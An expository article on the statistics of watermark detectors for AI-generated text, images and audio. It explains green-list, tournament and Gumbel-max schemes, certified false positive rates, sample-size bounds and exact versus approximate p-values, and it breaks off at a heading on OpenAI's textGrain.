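# Certified and Calibrated Error Rates for Watermark Detectors: What the Guarantees Cover

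## How a watermark detector reaches a verdict, and how it can be wrong

A watermark for AI-generated content is a statistical pattern that a provider embeds in text, images, audio or video as a model produces them. People cannot see the pattern, and a detector needs the secret key that determined it to find it. The detector uses the key to compute a score for how strongly the pattern appears, and flags the content if the score passes a threshold. Google marks the text of its Gemini chatbot this way, and Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 Claude models whose text now carries a mark.

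A watermark detector can flag content that never carried the watermark or miss content that does. A provider can sometimes prove in advance an upper limit on how often the first error occurs, which is unusual among tools for detecting AI content. This is possible because of how the watermark is embedded.

### Tokens, seeds and keys

Language models write in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. For example, "Hello, world!" might be split into four tokens (Li, Ruan and colleagues, 2024, *A Statistical Framework of Watermarks for Large Language Models*). A model's vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens; GPT-2's has 50,257. At each step, the model uses the text so far to assign a probability to every token in the vocabulary. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats.

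A watermarking system embeds the watermark in the random draw that picks each token. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about cold weather that could continue with "overcast" or "grey". Ordinarily, a random number determines which word appears. A watermarking system instead seeds the draw with a hash of the key and the last few tokens. A hash is a function whose output looks random but is always the same for the same input. The seeds look random to anyone without the key, but anyone with it can recompute the seed at each position in a finished text and check whether the words follow the seeds more closely than expected by chance. The check needs neither the model nor the prompt.

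### Four ways to place the mark

The design that is easiest to analyze comes from Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. In its keyed form, each step of generation runs as follows:

1. The model produces a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary.
2. A hash of the key and the preceding token (or the preceding few) seeds a random number generator.
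3. The generator splits the vocabulary at random into a green list, which holds a fraction γ of the tokens, and a red list, which holds the rest.
4. The system adds a constant δ to the logit of every green token, converts the logits into probabilities, and draws the next token.

A cruder version of the scheme bans red tokens outright, which prevents the model from writing "Obama" after "Barack" whenever "Obama" is red, even though that is almost always the right next word. Adding δ avoids this. Suppose γ is 0.25 and δ is 2. If the model finds every token equally likely, the boost raises the chance of a green token from 25% to about 71%. If the model is nearly certain of one token, that token is still almost always chosen, whichever list it is on. To check a text, the detector rebuilds the green list at each position and counts how many tokens are on it. When a person writes without the key,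 about a quarter of the tokens are green.

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, introduced in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024), replaces the lists with a knockout tournament. The seed, a hash of the key and the last four tokens, gives every token in the vocabulary a pseudorandom 0 or 1 for each round. In a three-round tournament, the system draws eight candidates from the model's own probabilities, allowing repeats, and pairs them off. The candidate with the higher first-round value advances, and a coin toss settles ties. The winners are then paired and compared on their second-round values, and so on until one token remains. Dathathri and colleagues generally use 30 rounds. With two candidates per match, each token keeps, on average over seeds, exactly the probability the model gave it, which is not true with a green list.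 The simplest detector averages the 0s and 1s of the tokens in a text, though Google also supplies a more elaborate Bayesian score. *On Google's SynthID-Text LLM Watermarking System* (Omidi, Dong and Wang, 2026) puts the expected average at 0.5 for unmarked text and higher for marked text. Claude's watermark is a version of this method.

Gumbel-max sampling is an older method. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls proposing it soon after he began a leave at OpenAI, before ChatGPT came out. The seed gives every token $w$ a number $U_w$ between 0 and 1, and the system picks the token with the largest value of $\log(U_w)/P_w$, where $P_w$ is the model's probability for that token. For example, a token with probability 0.9 and a $U$ of 0.5 scores −0.77, and a token with probability 0.01 beats it only if its own $U$ exceeds 0.992. Over random seeds, the system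 picks each token with exactly the probability the model gave it. The detector looks up $U$ for every token in the text and adds up $-\log(1-U)$, which averages 1 per token in unmarked text. The sum is higher in marked text because, as *Online LLM watermark detection via e-processes* (2026) notes, the chosen tokens have unusually large $U$ whenever the model had more than one possible token.

Image watermarks commonly hide a string of bits. An embedding program alters the picture too slightly for the eye to notice, and a companion decoder reads the string back out. In *SoK*, a survey of watermarking across media, Zhao, Gunn and colleagues (2024) call such marks "multi-bit" and point out that the string can also carry a message, such as the model version. The decoder returns a string for any picture, even one without a watermark, so the detector has to count how many bits agree with the provider's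 string. If the provider drew a 32-bit string at random, about 16 bits from an unrelated photograph will match it by chance. At least 28 bits will match in about one in 100,000 draws of the string.

### The test behind the verdict

Whatever the scheme, a detector reaches its verdict through a hypothesis test. Its starting assumption, the null hypothesis, is that the content is independent of the key, meaning that whoever or whatever made the content did so without the key. Kirchenbauer and colleagues phrase it this way for their green lists. Li and colleagues write the null hypothesis as "written by a human", which is narrower and a little misleading in practice. An essay from another company's model, marked with another key or with none, is also independent of the key under test, so a correct detector should treat it as unmarked.

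Zhao and colleagues build independence into their definition of the false positive rate, the share of unmarked content that the detector flags. A detector has a false positive rate of at most ε if, for any fixed content $x$,

$$\Pr_{\text{key}}[\text{the detector flags } x] \le \varepsilon .$$

The probability here is over the random draw of the key. The definition covers any content, including prose by someone writing in a second language, and makes no assumption about how people write. Detectors such as Pangram and GPTZero have no key. They learn the style of AI text, such as the frequent use of "quietly" that Anthropic mentions. Their error rates come from tests on samples of writing, and Zhao and colleagues note that such methods can offer no theoretical guarantee on false positives.

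To turn a score into a verdict, a detector computes a p-value, which is the probability of a score at least as high as the one observed under the null hypothesis that the content is unmarked. The operator chooses a target rate, α, and flags content whose p-value is α or less. If the p-values are correct, the detector flags unmarked content at a rate of at most α. The chance that a particular text is unmarked also depends on how common marked text is among the items that reach the detector, so a p-value of 0.001 does not mean there is a 0.1% chance that the text is unmarked.

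Statisticians call a false positive a type I error and a miss a type II error. A detector's detection power is the share of watermarked content it flags. Raising the threshold lowers both the false positive rate and the power, so a figure for power means little without the corresponding false positive rate.

A score below the threshold is weak evidence for any conclusion, since the text may be watermarked but too short for the detector to flag. In lecture slides from UC San Diego, the green-list detector returns "no evidence" for such a score, which is a better label than "not watermarked". The detector in Google's *SynthID* documentation has two thresholds and returns a third result, "uncertain", for scores between them.

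### An example with 200 tokens

Suppose a text has 200 scored tokens and the green list holds a quarter of the vocabulary. The scored tokens are those left after repeated pairs of consecutive tokens are counted only once, as Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest. Repeats can mislead a detector when each green list is seeded by the one preceding token, because the list that follows "Barack" is then the same every time under a given key. If "Obama" happens to be on that list, a long article about Barack Obama gains a green token at each mention of his full name, and this single coincidence could push an unwatermarked article over the threshold.

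If the text is unmarked, each token has one chance in four of being green. The expected count is 50, with a standard deviation of about 6.12. The detector finds 75. The usual score is $z$, the distance from the expected count in standard deviations:

$$z = \frac{75 - 50}{\sqrt{200 \times 0.25 \times 0.75}} \approx 4.08 .$$

A score of 4.08 has a p-value of about 2 in 100,000, which is the share of the area under a normal curve that lies beyond that score. This is an approximation, and the exact probability for a count like this one is somewhat larger. Kirchenbauer and colleagues mostly use a threshold of $z = 4$, which has a false positive rate of about 3 in 100,000 under the same curve. Seventy-five green tokens put the score just above the threshold. With 74, the score would be 3.92 and the detector would not flag the text. With a stricter target rate of 1 in 100,000, it would not flag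 75 either.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues measured both errors at about this length and with the same list size, on roughly 500 texts per setting. They generated the texts with OPT-1.3B, a small open model from 2022.

| Boost to green tokens (δ) | Power at z = 4 | Power at z = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.9% | 48.2% |
| 2 | 99.4% | 98.8% |
| 5 | 100% | 99.8% |

Raising the threshold from 4 to 5 makes the detector miss another quarter of the marked texts with the weak boost, but almost none with the stronger ones. The table of results shows no false positives in any of these runs. That is reassuring, but it is only weak evidence for a rate of 3 in 100,000. At that rate, 500 unmarked texts would produce 0.015 false positives on average, so a detector with a rate many times higher than promised would probably also have shown none. Confidence in a rate this small has to come from the mathematics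 of the key or from far larger samples.

### Why length and entropy matter

Three-eighths of the tokens in the example are green. If that share stays the same as the text gets longer, $z$ grows with the square root of the length. A text a quarter as long would score about 2.04, which an unmarked text reaches about one time in fifty. A text four times as long would score about 8.16, because chance alone is less likely to produce the same share of green tokens in a longer text.

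The strength of the lean depends on entropy, meaning how much real choice the model had at each step. The tournament shows the effect in a simple form. Let $C$ be the chance that two independent draws from the model give the same token. When the two competitors in a match are the same token, the tournament has nothing to select, and the winner's value averages 1/2. When they differ, the winner has a 1 unless both drew a 0, which gives an average of 3/4. Together the expected value is

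$$\tfrac{1}{2}C + \tfrac{3}{4}(1-C) = \frac{3-C}{4},$$

the formula that Omidi and colleagues use. A model with many good options has $C$ near 0 and an expected value near 0.75. A model that is certain of the next word has $C = 1$ and an expected value of 0.5, the same as unmarked text. Later rounds have less to work with, because each round uses up some of the available choice.

Some kinds of writing leave a model little choice of words, and so little room for a watermark. Anthropic's example is the title of Newton's *Principia*, where only "Mathematica" can come next, and it says that code generally carries less of the watermark than other text. Images and recordings are easier to watermark because nearly all of them contain plenty of randomness. In Kirchenbauer and colleagues' experiments on 200-token texts, with half the vocabulary green, almost all the misses were low-entropy passages.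 The detector caught all 375 texts in the upper three-quarters by entropy. One miss was a hockey report full of dates and times, with a $z$ of 2.40. Another was a near-verbatim copy of a newspaper story that the model had apparently memorized; its $z$ was −1.13, meaning it had fewer green tokens than expected by chance.

Low entropy therefore reduces detection power. It does not by itself raise the false positive rate, because that rate concerns content made without the key and does not depend on the options available to the model.

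Because detection depends on entropy, power figures published for one model are hard to apply to another. In Google's tests, as summarized by Omidi and colleagues, detectors caught 85% of 400-token answers watermarked with SynthID-Text and 73% of those watermarked with Gumbel-max sampling. The answers came from Gemma 7B, an open Google model tuned to follow instructions. These rates are lower than those in the table above, even though the texts were twice as long and the false positive rate, at 1%, was far more lenient. The shortfall is probably due partly to the methods, since neither distorts the model's probabilities as a strong green-list boost does, and partly to lower entropy. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger or more advanced models tend to concentrate probability on fewer next words, and that training on human feedback can narrow the choice further. Detection rates measured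 on a small model from 2022 may well overstate how detectable the same watermark is on a current one.

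## What it means to certify an error rate

Researchers use "certified" and "provable" for very different guarantees. *Luminark* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls its image watermark "probabilistically-certified" because it is possible to calculate how often an unmarked picture would match a randomly drawn pattern. *Certifiably Robust Image Watermark* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses a certificate to mean that small enough changes to a picture cannot alter the detector's verdict. *CertMark* (2026) describes a "certified decoder" for messages hidden in text. The decoder limits the chance of accepting a wrong message, and returns nothing when it cannot keep that chance low enough. *RAW* (2024) offers "provable guarantees" on the false positive rate of an image detector, but they hold only if new images follow the same distribution as a sample the provider already has.

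Five questions separate these promises:

1. Which error does the guarantee bound?
2. What does the probability run over: the key, the content, the calibration sample, or noise that the detector adds?
3. For which content does it hold?
4. Which alterations of the content does it allow?
5. Did someone prove it, derive it from a finite sample, or only measure it?

The table gives the answers for three of these systems and for *TextSeal* (2026), a text watermark whose developers checked its false positive rate on a million unmarked Wikipedia passages.

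| | Error | What is random | Content | Alterations | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | False positives | The key | Any fixed image | Any made without knowledge of the key | Proof |
| *RAW* | What it calls false positives | The sample and the new image | Images like those in the sample | Minor ones, with a smoothed detector | Proof, if the sample is representative |
| Jiang and colleagues | Both | Noise the detector adds | The images tested | Any below a set size | Proof, plus an estimate from noisy copies |
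| *TextSeal* | False positives | The choice of passages | Wikipedia passages of 256 tokens | None | Measurement |

The argument in *RAW* assumes that a new image resembles the provider's *watermarked* images, but a false positive usually means that an unmarked image was flagged. The "certified false positive rate" of Jiang and colleagues is the share of 1,000 unmarked test images that an attacker might be able to push over the threshold with a small change. The mathematics covers every such change to those images, but the share is measured and could differ on other images. The detector estimates each image's bound from 10,000 noisy copies with 99.9% confidence, so about one bound in a thousand may be wrong.

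A guarantee also applies only to a specific decision rule, and one watermark can have several. Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026), in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, tested TrustMark, which hides 100 bits in an image, some of them for error correction. A verifier can treat an image as watermarked if the decoder finds any valid codeword. Under that rule, TrustMark's variants flagged between 5.9% and 15.3% of unmarked images. With the same image and decoder, a verifier can instead compare the bits with the payload it expects, and set the threshold so that random bits would pass at most one time in a million.

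### A bound that holds for every text

Zhao and colleagues' definition requires the detector to flag any fixed content $x$ with probability at most ε over the draw of the key. The content must be chosen before the provider draws the key. They consider it essential to a detector's credibility that the bound hold for all content, because a bound that held only for typical content would allow the detector to flag some kinds of content disproportionately. *Global Sketch-Based Watermarking for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) proves a bound of this type and calls it "key-randomized", a useful label because it identifies the key as the source of randomness.

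The bound also covers edited versions of an unmarked text, since these are unmarked too, provided the editor knew nothing about the key. The definition gives no protection against an attacker who learns about the key by submitting one version after another to the detector and keeping the changes that raise the score.

The definition also averages over keys, but a provider usually draws one key and keeps it. *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (Dao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the key in use can do worse than the average. An alternative is to fix the key and treat the content as random. *Guidance Watermarking for Diffusion Models* (2025) compares the two approaches for images and finds the second harder to justify, because it requires a model of how the detector responds to all kinds of unmarked pictures. In its tests of three published image decoders, the false positive rate averaged over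 ten random keys agreed with the formula. But when the key was chosen to match a decoder's bias, about one unmarked image in a hundred passed a threshold meant to admit one in a million.

### Why a bound on missed detections needs entropy

No similar bound on missed detections can hold for every prompt. When a model repeats a sentence at a user's request, the output is the same whatever the key. The sentence is therefore fixed content, so the detector can flag it for at most a fraction ε of keys and must miss it for the rest.

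The same argument shows how much choice a watermark needs. If the model can give only $M$ different replies to a prompt, the chance that the detector flags the reply is at most the sum of the chances of flagging each one:

$$\text{detection power} \le M\varepsilon .$$

When ε is one in a million, any watermark needs at least 900,000 possible replies to reach a detection power of 90%. This is about the number of outcomes of 20 coin flips.

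Guarantees against missed detections therefore carry a condition. For unaltered content, the definition from Zhao and colleagues becomes

$$\text{for every prompt}:\quad \Pr_{\text{key},\,x}[\text{the detector misses } x \text{ and } P(x) \text{ holds}] \le \varepsilon ,$$

where $x$ is now the watermarked reply and $P$ usually requires $x$ to contain enough entropy. The probability runs over the key and over the model's own choices. A common measure is empirical entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives this particular reply. *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (2024) explains it as the number of random bits needed to draw the reply. A reply that had one chance in a million of appearing has about 20 bits.

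The scheme of Christ, Gunn and Zamir, as restated in *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024), guarantees that the detector catches every stretch of a reply that has enough entropy for its length, except with negligible probability. Theorists call a guarantee against missed detections completeness and a guarantee against false positives soundness. *LLM Watermarking Using Mixtures and Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2025) proves both for its own scheme and describes the entropy assumption behind completeness as "nearly necessary".

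A completeness theorem bounds the probability that a reply has enough entropy and the detector still misses it, so a missed reply with too little entropy does not count as a failure. The theorem can therefore hold for a detector that misses most of what a model writes, if most of that text has too little entropy. To calculate detection power from the theorem, one has to measure how often a particular model's output meets the entropy condition.

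A watermark needs more entropy if it must remain detectable after edits. *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) gives the example of a model that writes a long string of the words "Zero" and "One", each with probability one half. An editor who may change half the words can turn any such string into any one of at least half of all possible strings. A detector that still recognizes the watermark after every such edit must therefore have a false positive rate of at least one half on random strings. The paper does prove a guarantee when a fixed share of the tokens have only one bit of entropy each, but it covers substitutions made at random, at a rate below one half. The proof also assumes, as is standard in this field, that a certain cryptographic problem is hard to solve.

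### What a clean test run establishes

Without a proof, a developer can run the detector on unmarked content and count the flags. Suppose it flags none of $n$ texts drawn independently from some population. If its false positive rate on that population were $p$, the probability of this result would be $(1-p)^n$. The result is therefore strong evidence against any value of $p$ that makes this probability very small.

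The standard method, the Clopper–Pearson interval, turns this into a bound. A two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% for error at each end, so the upper limit is the rate at which a clean run would have a 2.5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.025 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.025^{1/n} .$$

For $n = 500$ this gives 0.74%. *TANGO* (Arabi, Weinberger and colleagues, 2026) describes a watermark for language models that fill in words in no fixed order. Its key sorts the vocabulary into three colors, and the detector counts pairs of nearby tokens whose colors satisfy a fixed rule. Using the LLaDA model's vocabulary, the detector flagged none of 500 ordinary web texts at a threshold of $z = 4$. That result alone supports a limit of 0.74%, more than 200 times the 3 in 100,000 that a normal curve gives for that threshold.

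A developer who cares only about the upper limit can put the whole 5% on that side, which lowers the bound for 500 texts to 0.60%. The number of texts needed is then roughly 3 divided by the rate to be ruled out.

| Rate to rule out | Texts needed with no flags, one-sided 95% | Texts needed with no flags, two-sided 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 368 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 3,688 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 | about 369,000 |
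| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | about 3.7 million |

Few test sets come close to the sizes in the lower rows. Kazempourradi and colleagues had 85 images and six video clips. Even with no flags, the true rate could be as high as 4.2% for the images and 46% for the clips. They ran the decoders on several versions of each item, such as compressed or cropped copies, but counted each original only once. Copies of one picture tend to pass or fail together, so testing four copies provides much less evidence than testing four different pictures. *Guidance Watermarking for Diffusion Models* checked corrected versions of the three decoders on a million images, which confirmed the formula only down to rates of about one in a million. Many watermark papers quote far lower rates, which are supported only by the formula.

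The bound covers only the population sampled and the detector that scored it. When Arabi and colleagues built the same watermark on another model, Dream, the threshold of 4 flagged 3 of 300 texts from the same web corpus as before. Dream has its own vocabulary and therefore its own colors, and ordinary prose satisfied the rule more often than chance would predict. The Clopper–Pearson interval for 3 flags in 300 runs from about 0.2% to 2.9%. Even its lower end is far above the theoretical rate of 3 in 100,000, so 300 texts were enough to refute that rate, although they would have been far too few to confirm it. Thresholds calibrated on sample data have a similar limit, since they assume that the sample and the content the detector later scores are exchangeable.

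Reusing test data weakens the bound further. *Constitution-Guided Watermarking* (2026) reports Clopper–Pearson intervals from 5,000 unmarked texts per detector, but results on those texts had already helped to select the configurations. The paper therefore correctly calls the intervals "descriptive, not guarantees after adaptive selection". Suppose a developer tests 20 detectors, each on 500 fresh unmarked texts, and each has a true false-positive rate of 1%. Each detector has a 0.7% chance of producing no false positives, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is about 12%. The developer would then pick that detector and report an upper limit of 0.74%, which is below its true rate.

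An error rate computed from a formula also depends on assumptions. Kazempourradi and colleagues call the evidence for a detector "analytic" when a formula gives a rate of one in a million or less and no unmarked item passed the test. They call it "observed" when only the second condition holds. Their formula assumes that the bits decoded from an unmarked image are independent fair coin flips. They found their data consistent with this assumption but note that such data cannot prove it. If the expected payload were drawn at random, each match would be a fair coin flip whatever the decoder does, but the bound would again be an average over payloads.

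### A detector that never flags anything

A detector that returns "no evidence" for everything provably has a false positive rate of zero for every key and every text, under every possible alteration. Only the first of the five questions reveals the problem, which is that the guarantee bounds false positives while the false negative rate is 100%. A detector that ignores the content and flags 1% of items at random is hardly better, because it meets a target false positive rate of 1% but its detection power is also 1%.

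Real detectors can end up in this position unintentionally. The audio watermarks AudioSeal and WavMark carry 16 bits. Random bits match all 16 with probability $2^{-16}$, or about 1 in 65,000, so a test of the payload with a target rate of one in a million could never flag anything. Kazempourradi and colleagues therefore had to rely on the two detectors' own presence scores, and had no formula to bound the error. Short texts have the same problem. If the green list holds a quarter of the vocabulary, nine tokens are all green by chance about 4 times in a million, so an exact test with the same target rate cannot flag a text with nine scored tokens, even if all are green. A provider could truthfully report that its detector has never flagged a message this short by mistake, because the detector cannot flag such messages at all.

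A false positive certificate is therefore informative only alongside the detection power at the same threshold, for content of the same length and kind.

### From a procedure to a single verdict

Suppose a detector has a proved false positive rate of at most 1 in 100,000, and a school system runs it on a million essays, none of them watermarked. On average over keys, it will flag up to ten essays. All of those flags are wrong, but the certificate is still valid. A teacher who reads "1 in 100,000" as the chance that a flagged student is innocent is mistaken, because the rate only limits how often the detector flags unwatermarked text.

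Running the test again on the same essay adds no evidence. Once the provider has drawn the key and the student has written the essay, nothing random is left, so the detector will return the same score every time.

Jiang and colleagues' method calculates a bound for each picture, so its certificates apply to single items. It certifies only that the detector's verdict is stable under small changes to the picture. If the detector wrongly flags an unmarked photograph by a wide enough margin, the method will certify that verdict too, and the detector will also flag every slightly altered copy.

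## False positive rates proved from the secret key

A provider can calculate the false positive rate of a keyed detector without knowing anything about how people write. If a text already exists when the provider draws a key at random, the values that the detector looks up for its words are random numbers unrelated to the words. The score counts these numbers or adds them up, so its distribution follows from the design of the watermark. That distribution is the same for the Gettysburg Address, a tax form and a student's essay if all three have the same number of scored tokens.

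The p-value is then a probability over freshly drawn keys for one fixed text. *AutoMark* (2026), which describes a system where AI agents propose new watermarks for automatic testing, uses the same kind of probability in its proofs. The p-value calculation depends on the looked-up values behaving like independent random numbers and on the content being independent of the key.

### From the key to a distribution

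For a green-list watermark, a random key puts any given token on the green list with probability γ, whatever the context before it. If the lists for different contexts are independent, the number of green tokens $G$ among $n$ scored tokens has a binomial distribution, and the p-value for a count of $g$ is

$$\Pr[G \ge g] = \sum_{k=g}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\gamma^k(1-\gamma)^{n-k}.$$

A negligible dependence remains when a text contains both "the cat" and "the dog". The detector checks both second words against the same green list, which has a fixed size, so if "cat" is green, "dog" is slightly less likely to be. With γ at 0.25 and GPT-2's vocabulary, this lowers the chance that both are green by about four in a million.

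The Gumbel-max score is a sum of $-\log(1-U)$ over the tokens. In unmarked text, each $U$ is uniform between 0 and 1, so for any $s \ge 0$

$$\Pr[-\log(1-U) \ge s] = \Pr[U \ge 1-e^{-s}] = e^{-s}.$$

This is the exponential distribution with mean 1. The sum $S$ of $n$ independent exponentials has a known distribution, Gamma($n$, 1), with mean $n$ and variance $n$. Its upper tail gives the p-value for an observed sum $s$:

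$$\Pr[S \ge s] = \sum_{k=0}^{n-1} \frac{e^{-s}s^k}{k!}.$$

Image watermarks such as Stable Signature and VideoSeal lead back to the binomial. If the provider drew its string of $k$ bits uniformly at random, independently of the trained extractor that reads bits from a picture, then each extracted bit matches with probability one half, and the matches are independent because the bits of the string are. The chance of at least $m$ matches is

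$$2^{-k}\sum_{j=m}^{k}\binom{k}{j}.$$

For a 48-bit string, a target false positive rate of one in a million requires at least 41 matching bits. By chance, 40 or more bits match about 1.7 times in a million, and 41 or more match about 0.3 times in a million.

GaussMark, which Block, Rakhlin and Sekhari introduced in 2025, works without token lookups. Its key $Z$ is a set of independent standard normal numbers, one for each entry in one of the model's weight matrices. The provider adds $\sigma Z$ to that matrix and generates text with the altered model. To test a text $x$, the detector runs the original model on it and computes the gradient $g(x)$, which gives the effect of a small change in each weight on the log-likelihood of $x$. The score is

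$$T(x) = \frac{\langle Z, g(x)\rangle}{\lVert g(x)\rVert}.$$

A fixed text has a fixed gradient, so the numerator is a weighted sum of independent normal numbers. Such a sum is exactly normal, here with mean 0 and variance $\lVert g(x)\rVert^2$, and dividing by the length of the gradient makes the variance 1. For example, with only two weights and a gradient of (3, 4), the score is $(3Z_1 + 4Z_2)/5$, whose variance is $(9+16)/25 = 1$. The score of any fixed text, however short, is therefore exactly standard normal, provided the gradient is not zero. Marked text scores higher because adding $\sigma Z$ to the weights raises the log-likelihood of $x$ by roughly $\sigma\langle Z, g(x)\rangle$, so the altered model is more likely to produce texts whose gradients point along $Z$. The drawback is that the detector needs the model itself.

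Dao and colleagues tested these distributions on 12 text corpora and 8 sets of images, all unwatermarked. They used 1,000 random keys per scheme, up to 10,000 items per dataset and a target rate of 1%. The last column gives the false positive rate, averaged over keys, for the dataset where that average was highest.

| Scheme | Score | Distribution on unmarked content | Highest average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
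| Green list | Green tokens | Binomial($n$, γ) | 0.90% |
| Gumbel-max | Sum of $-\log(1-U)$ | Gamma($n$, 1) | 0.95% |
| GaussMark | Projection of gradient on key | Normal(0, 1) | 1.00% |
| Stable Signature | Matching bits | Binomial($k$, ½) | 0.70% |
| VideoSeal | Matching bits | Binomial($k$, ½) | 0.73% |

The average false positive rates were all within the target, although many individual keys exceeded it. Tests based on green-token counts have average rates below 1% partly because counts are whole numbers. With 200 scored tokens and γ at 0.25, an unmarked text has 65 or more green tokens 1.03% of the time and 66 or more 0.68% of the time. An exact test with a target of 1% must therefore require at least 66, which makes its real rate 0.68%.

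### The 200-token example, finished

The text in the earlier example had 75 green tokens where chance would give 50, a $z$ of 4.08. Under the normal curve, the p-value is 2.2 in 100,000. The exact binomial tail is

$$\Pr[G \ge 75] = \sum_{k=75}^{200}\binom{200}{k}(0.25)^k(0.75)^{200-k} \approx 6.2 \times 10^{-5},$$

or 6.2 in 100,000. The approximation understates the p-value by a factor of about 2.8. In fact, the chance of exactly 75 green tokens is already 2.9 in 100,000, more than the normal curve gives for 75 and every higher count together.

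Part of the gap comes from applying a smooth curve to whole numbers. The usual correction, which measures from 74.5 instead of 75, raises the approximate p-value to 3.2 in 100,000, still about half the true value. The rest comes mostly from skew. An unmarked text can exceed the expected count by as many as 150 green tokens but can fall short by at most 50, so the upper tail is longer than the lower one, while a normal curve has two equal tails. The error grows further out:

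| Threshold | Green tokens needed | Rate under the normal curve | Exact rate | Exact ÷ normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $z$ = 2.33 | 65 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 97 | 1.03 |
| $z$ = 4 | 75 | 1 in 31,600 | 1 in 16,300 | 1.9 |
| $z$ = 5 | 81 | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 930,000 | 3.8 |
| $z$ = 6 | 87 | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 108 million | 9.4 |

The two tests differ little at a target false positive rate of 1%, but the difference matters at the very low rates that make watermarks attractive as evidence. A detector with a threshold of $z = 4$ would flag the example text, but an exact test set to the false positive rate that the normal curve gives for that threshold would not, because it requires 77 green tokens.

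Gumbel-max sums are also skewed. For 200 scored tokens of unmarked text, the expected sum is 200 and the standard deviation is about 14.1. If the sum is 260, the normal curve gives a p-value of 1.1 in 100,000, but the exact Gamma tail is about 4.75 in 100,000, more than four times as large.

### Exact tests and repeated pairs

Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues found this problem in practice in *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023). As Dao and colleagues recount, Fernandez's team tested detectors on unmarked text, pooled the results over ten keys, and measured false positive rates above the promised ones. The team replaced approximate tests with exact ones and had the detector count each repeated pair of context and token only once, as Kirchenbauer and colleagues had already suggested for green lists.

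The second change can matter far more than the first. Suppose the 200-token text contains "Barack Obama" 20 times, and the other 180 pairs are all different. If the preceding token seeds each list, the 20 occurrences of "Obama" are all green or all red. Counting them separately leaves the expected number of green tokens at 50 but raises the standard deviation from 6.1 to 10.4.

To reach 75 green tokens, the text then needs "Obama" to be green and at least 55 of the other 180 tokens to be green. These have probabilities of 25% and 5.3%, which multiply to 1.3%. The chance of reaching 75 without "Obama" is negligible. A binomial test on all 200 tokens would still give a p-value of 6.2 in 100,000, which is too small by a factor of more than 200. The binomial formula is exact for 200 independent draws, but the key supplied only 181 here.

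Counting each pair once restores the assumption but discards some evidence, because the detector now scores 181 tokens instead of 200. For a fixed text, the list of distinct pairs does not depend on the key, so the number of scored tokens is fixed too. *AutoMark* relies on this in its proofs. The calculation would no longer apply if an investigator used the scores to choose which passages to keep, because this would favor passages where the key happened to give high values.

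Exact tests have not fully replaced the z-test. *Signature filtering* (2026), which presents a method for strengthening text detectors, describes a z-test for green lists and an exact Gamma tail for Gumbel-max sums. Dao and colleagues replaced the original green-list z-test with the exact binomial tail, so their table entry for that scheme describes the corrected detector.

### TextSeal's matched Gamma curve

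*TextSeal*, a watermark from Meta, builds on Gumbel-max sampling. Gumbel-max with a single key always gives the same reply to the same prompt, so TextSeal has two keys and picks one at random for each token. The detector cannot know which key produced a given token, so it computes both scores and combines them, with a share $1-a$ for one key and $a$ for the other. It also gives each token a weight $w_i$ between 0.1 and 1, which is higher where an auxiliary model finds more entropy. The total score is

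$$S = \sum_i w_i\left[(1-a)s_i^{(1)} + a\,s_i^{(2)}\right],$$

where $s_i^{(1)}$ and $s_i^{(2)}$ are the token's scores under each key.

On unmarked text, every $s$ is still exponential with mean 1, and the weights depend on the text and the auxiliary model but not on the keys. The exact distribution of $S$ has a formula, but *TextSeal* avoids it because it is numerically unstable when weights are similar and slow to evaluate for long texts. The detector uses a Gamma curve with the same mean and variance instead:

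$$\mu = \sum_i w_i, \qquad \sigma^2 = \left[(1-a)^2 + a^2\right]\sum_i w_i^2, \qquad \text{shape } \frac{\mu^2}{\sigma^2}, \quad \text{scale } \frac{\sigma^2}{\mu}.$$

If all the weights are 1 and $a$ is one half, the match is exact. With 200 tokens, the shape is 400 and the scale is 0.5, which is the true distribution of a sum of 400 exponentials that each have mean 0.5. With unequal weights, the match is only approximate. Write $v_j$ for the coefficient of each exponential in the sum. The true distribution has a third central moment of $2\sum v_j^3$, and the matched curve has $2(\sum v_j^2)^2/\sum v_j$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the matched value is never larger than the true one, so the curve has too little skew. It therefore understates p-values far out in the tail, which leads to more false positives.

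The error is usually small. If one key produced all 200 tokens, half with weight 1 and half with weight 0.1, the true skewness would be 0.197, compared with 0.183 for the matched curve and 0 for a normal curve. In Dao and colleagues' tests with a target of 1%, TextSeal's false positive rate, averaged over keys, was at most 0.90% on any dataset.

*TextSeal2* (2026), a successor, keeps the matched Gamma curve for entropy-weighted scores and checks several detectors at lower rates. Its test pooled 100,000 p-values from unmarked text, so about 100 should fall below 0.001. At that level and above, every detector was within a factor of 1.3 of its nominal rate. Chance alone can easily move a count of 100 by 20 in either direction, so the agreement is good. A pool of this size provides little evidence about a target of 1 in 100,000, because only one p-value should fall below that threshold.

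Some recent detectors avoid the approximation. *AutoMark* proves that a detector may adapt its scoring as it moves through a text. If the rule for each position uses only key values from earlier positions, the next value is still uniform regardless of those values, and the unweighted sum follows a Gamma distribution exactly. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca*, published on December 2, 2026, describes a weighted detector for Gumbel-max sampling that gives "exact conservative p-values" without calibration. A conservative p-value may be larger than necessary, which can reduce detection power but cannot raise the false positive rate above the target. Mistral supports the system with machine-checked proofs.

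### OpenAI's textGrain

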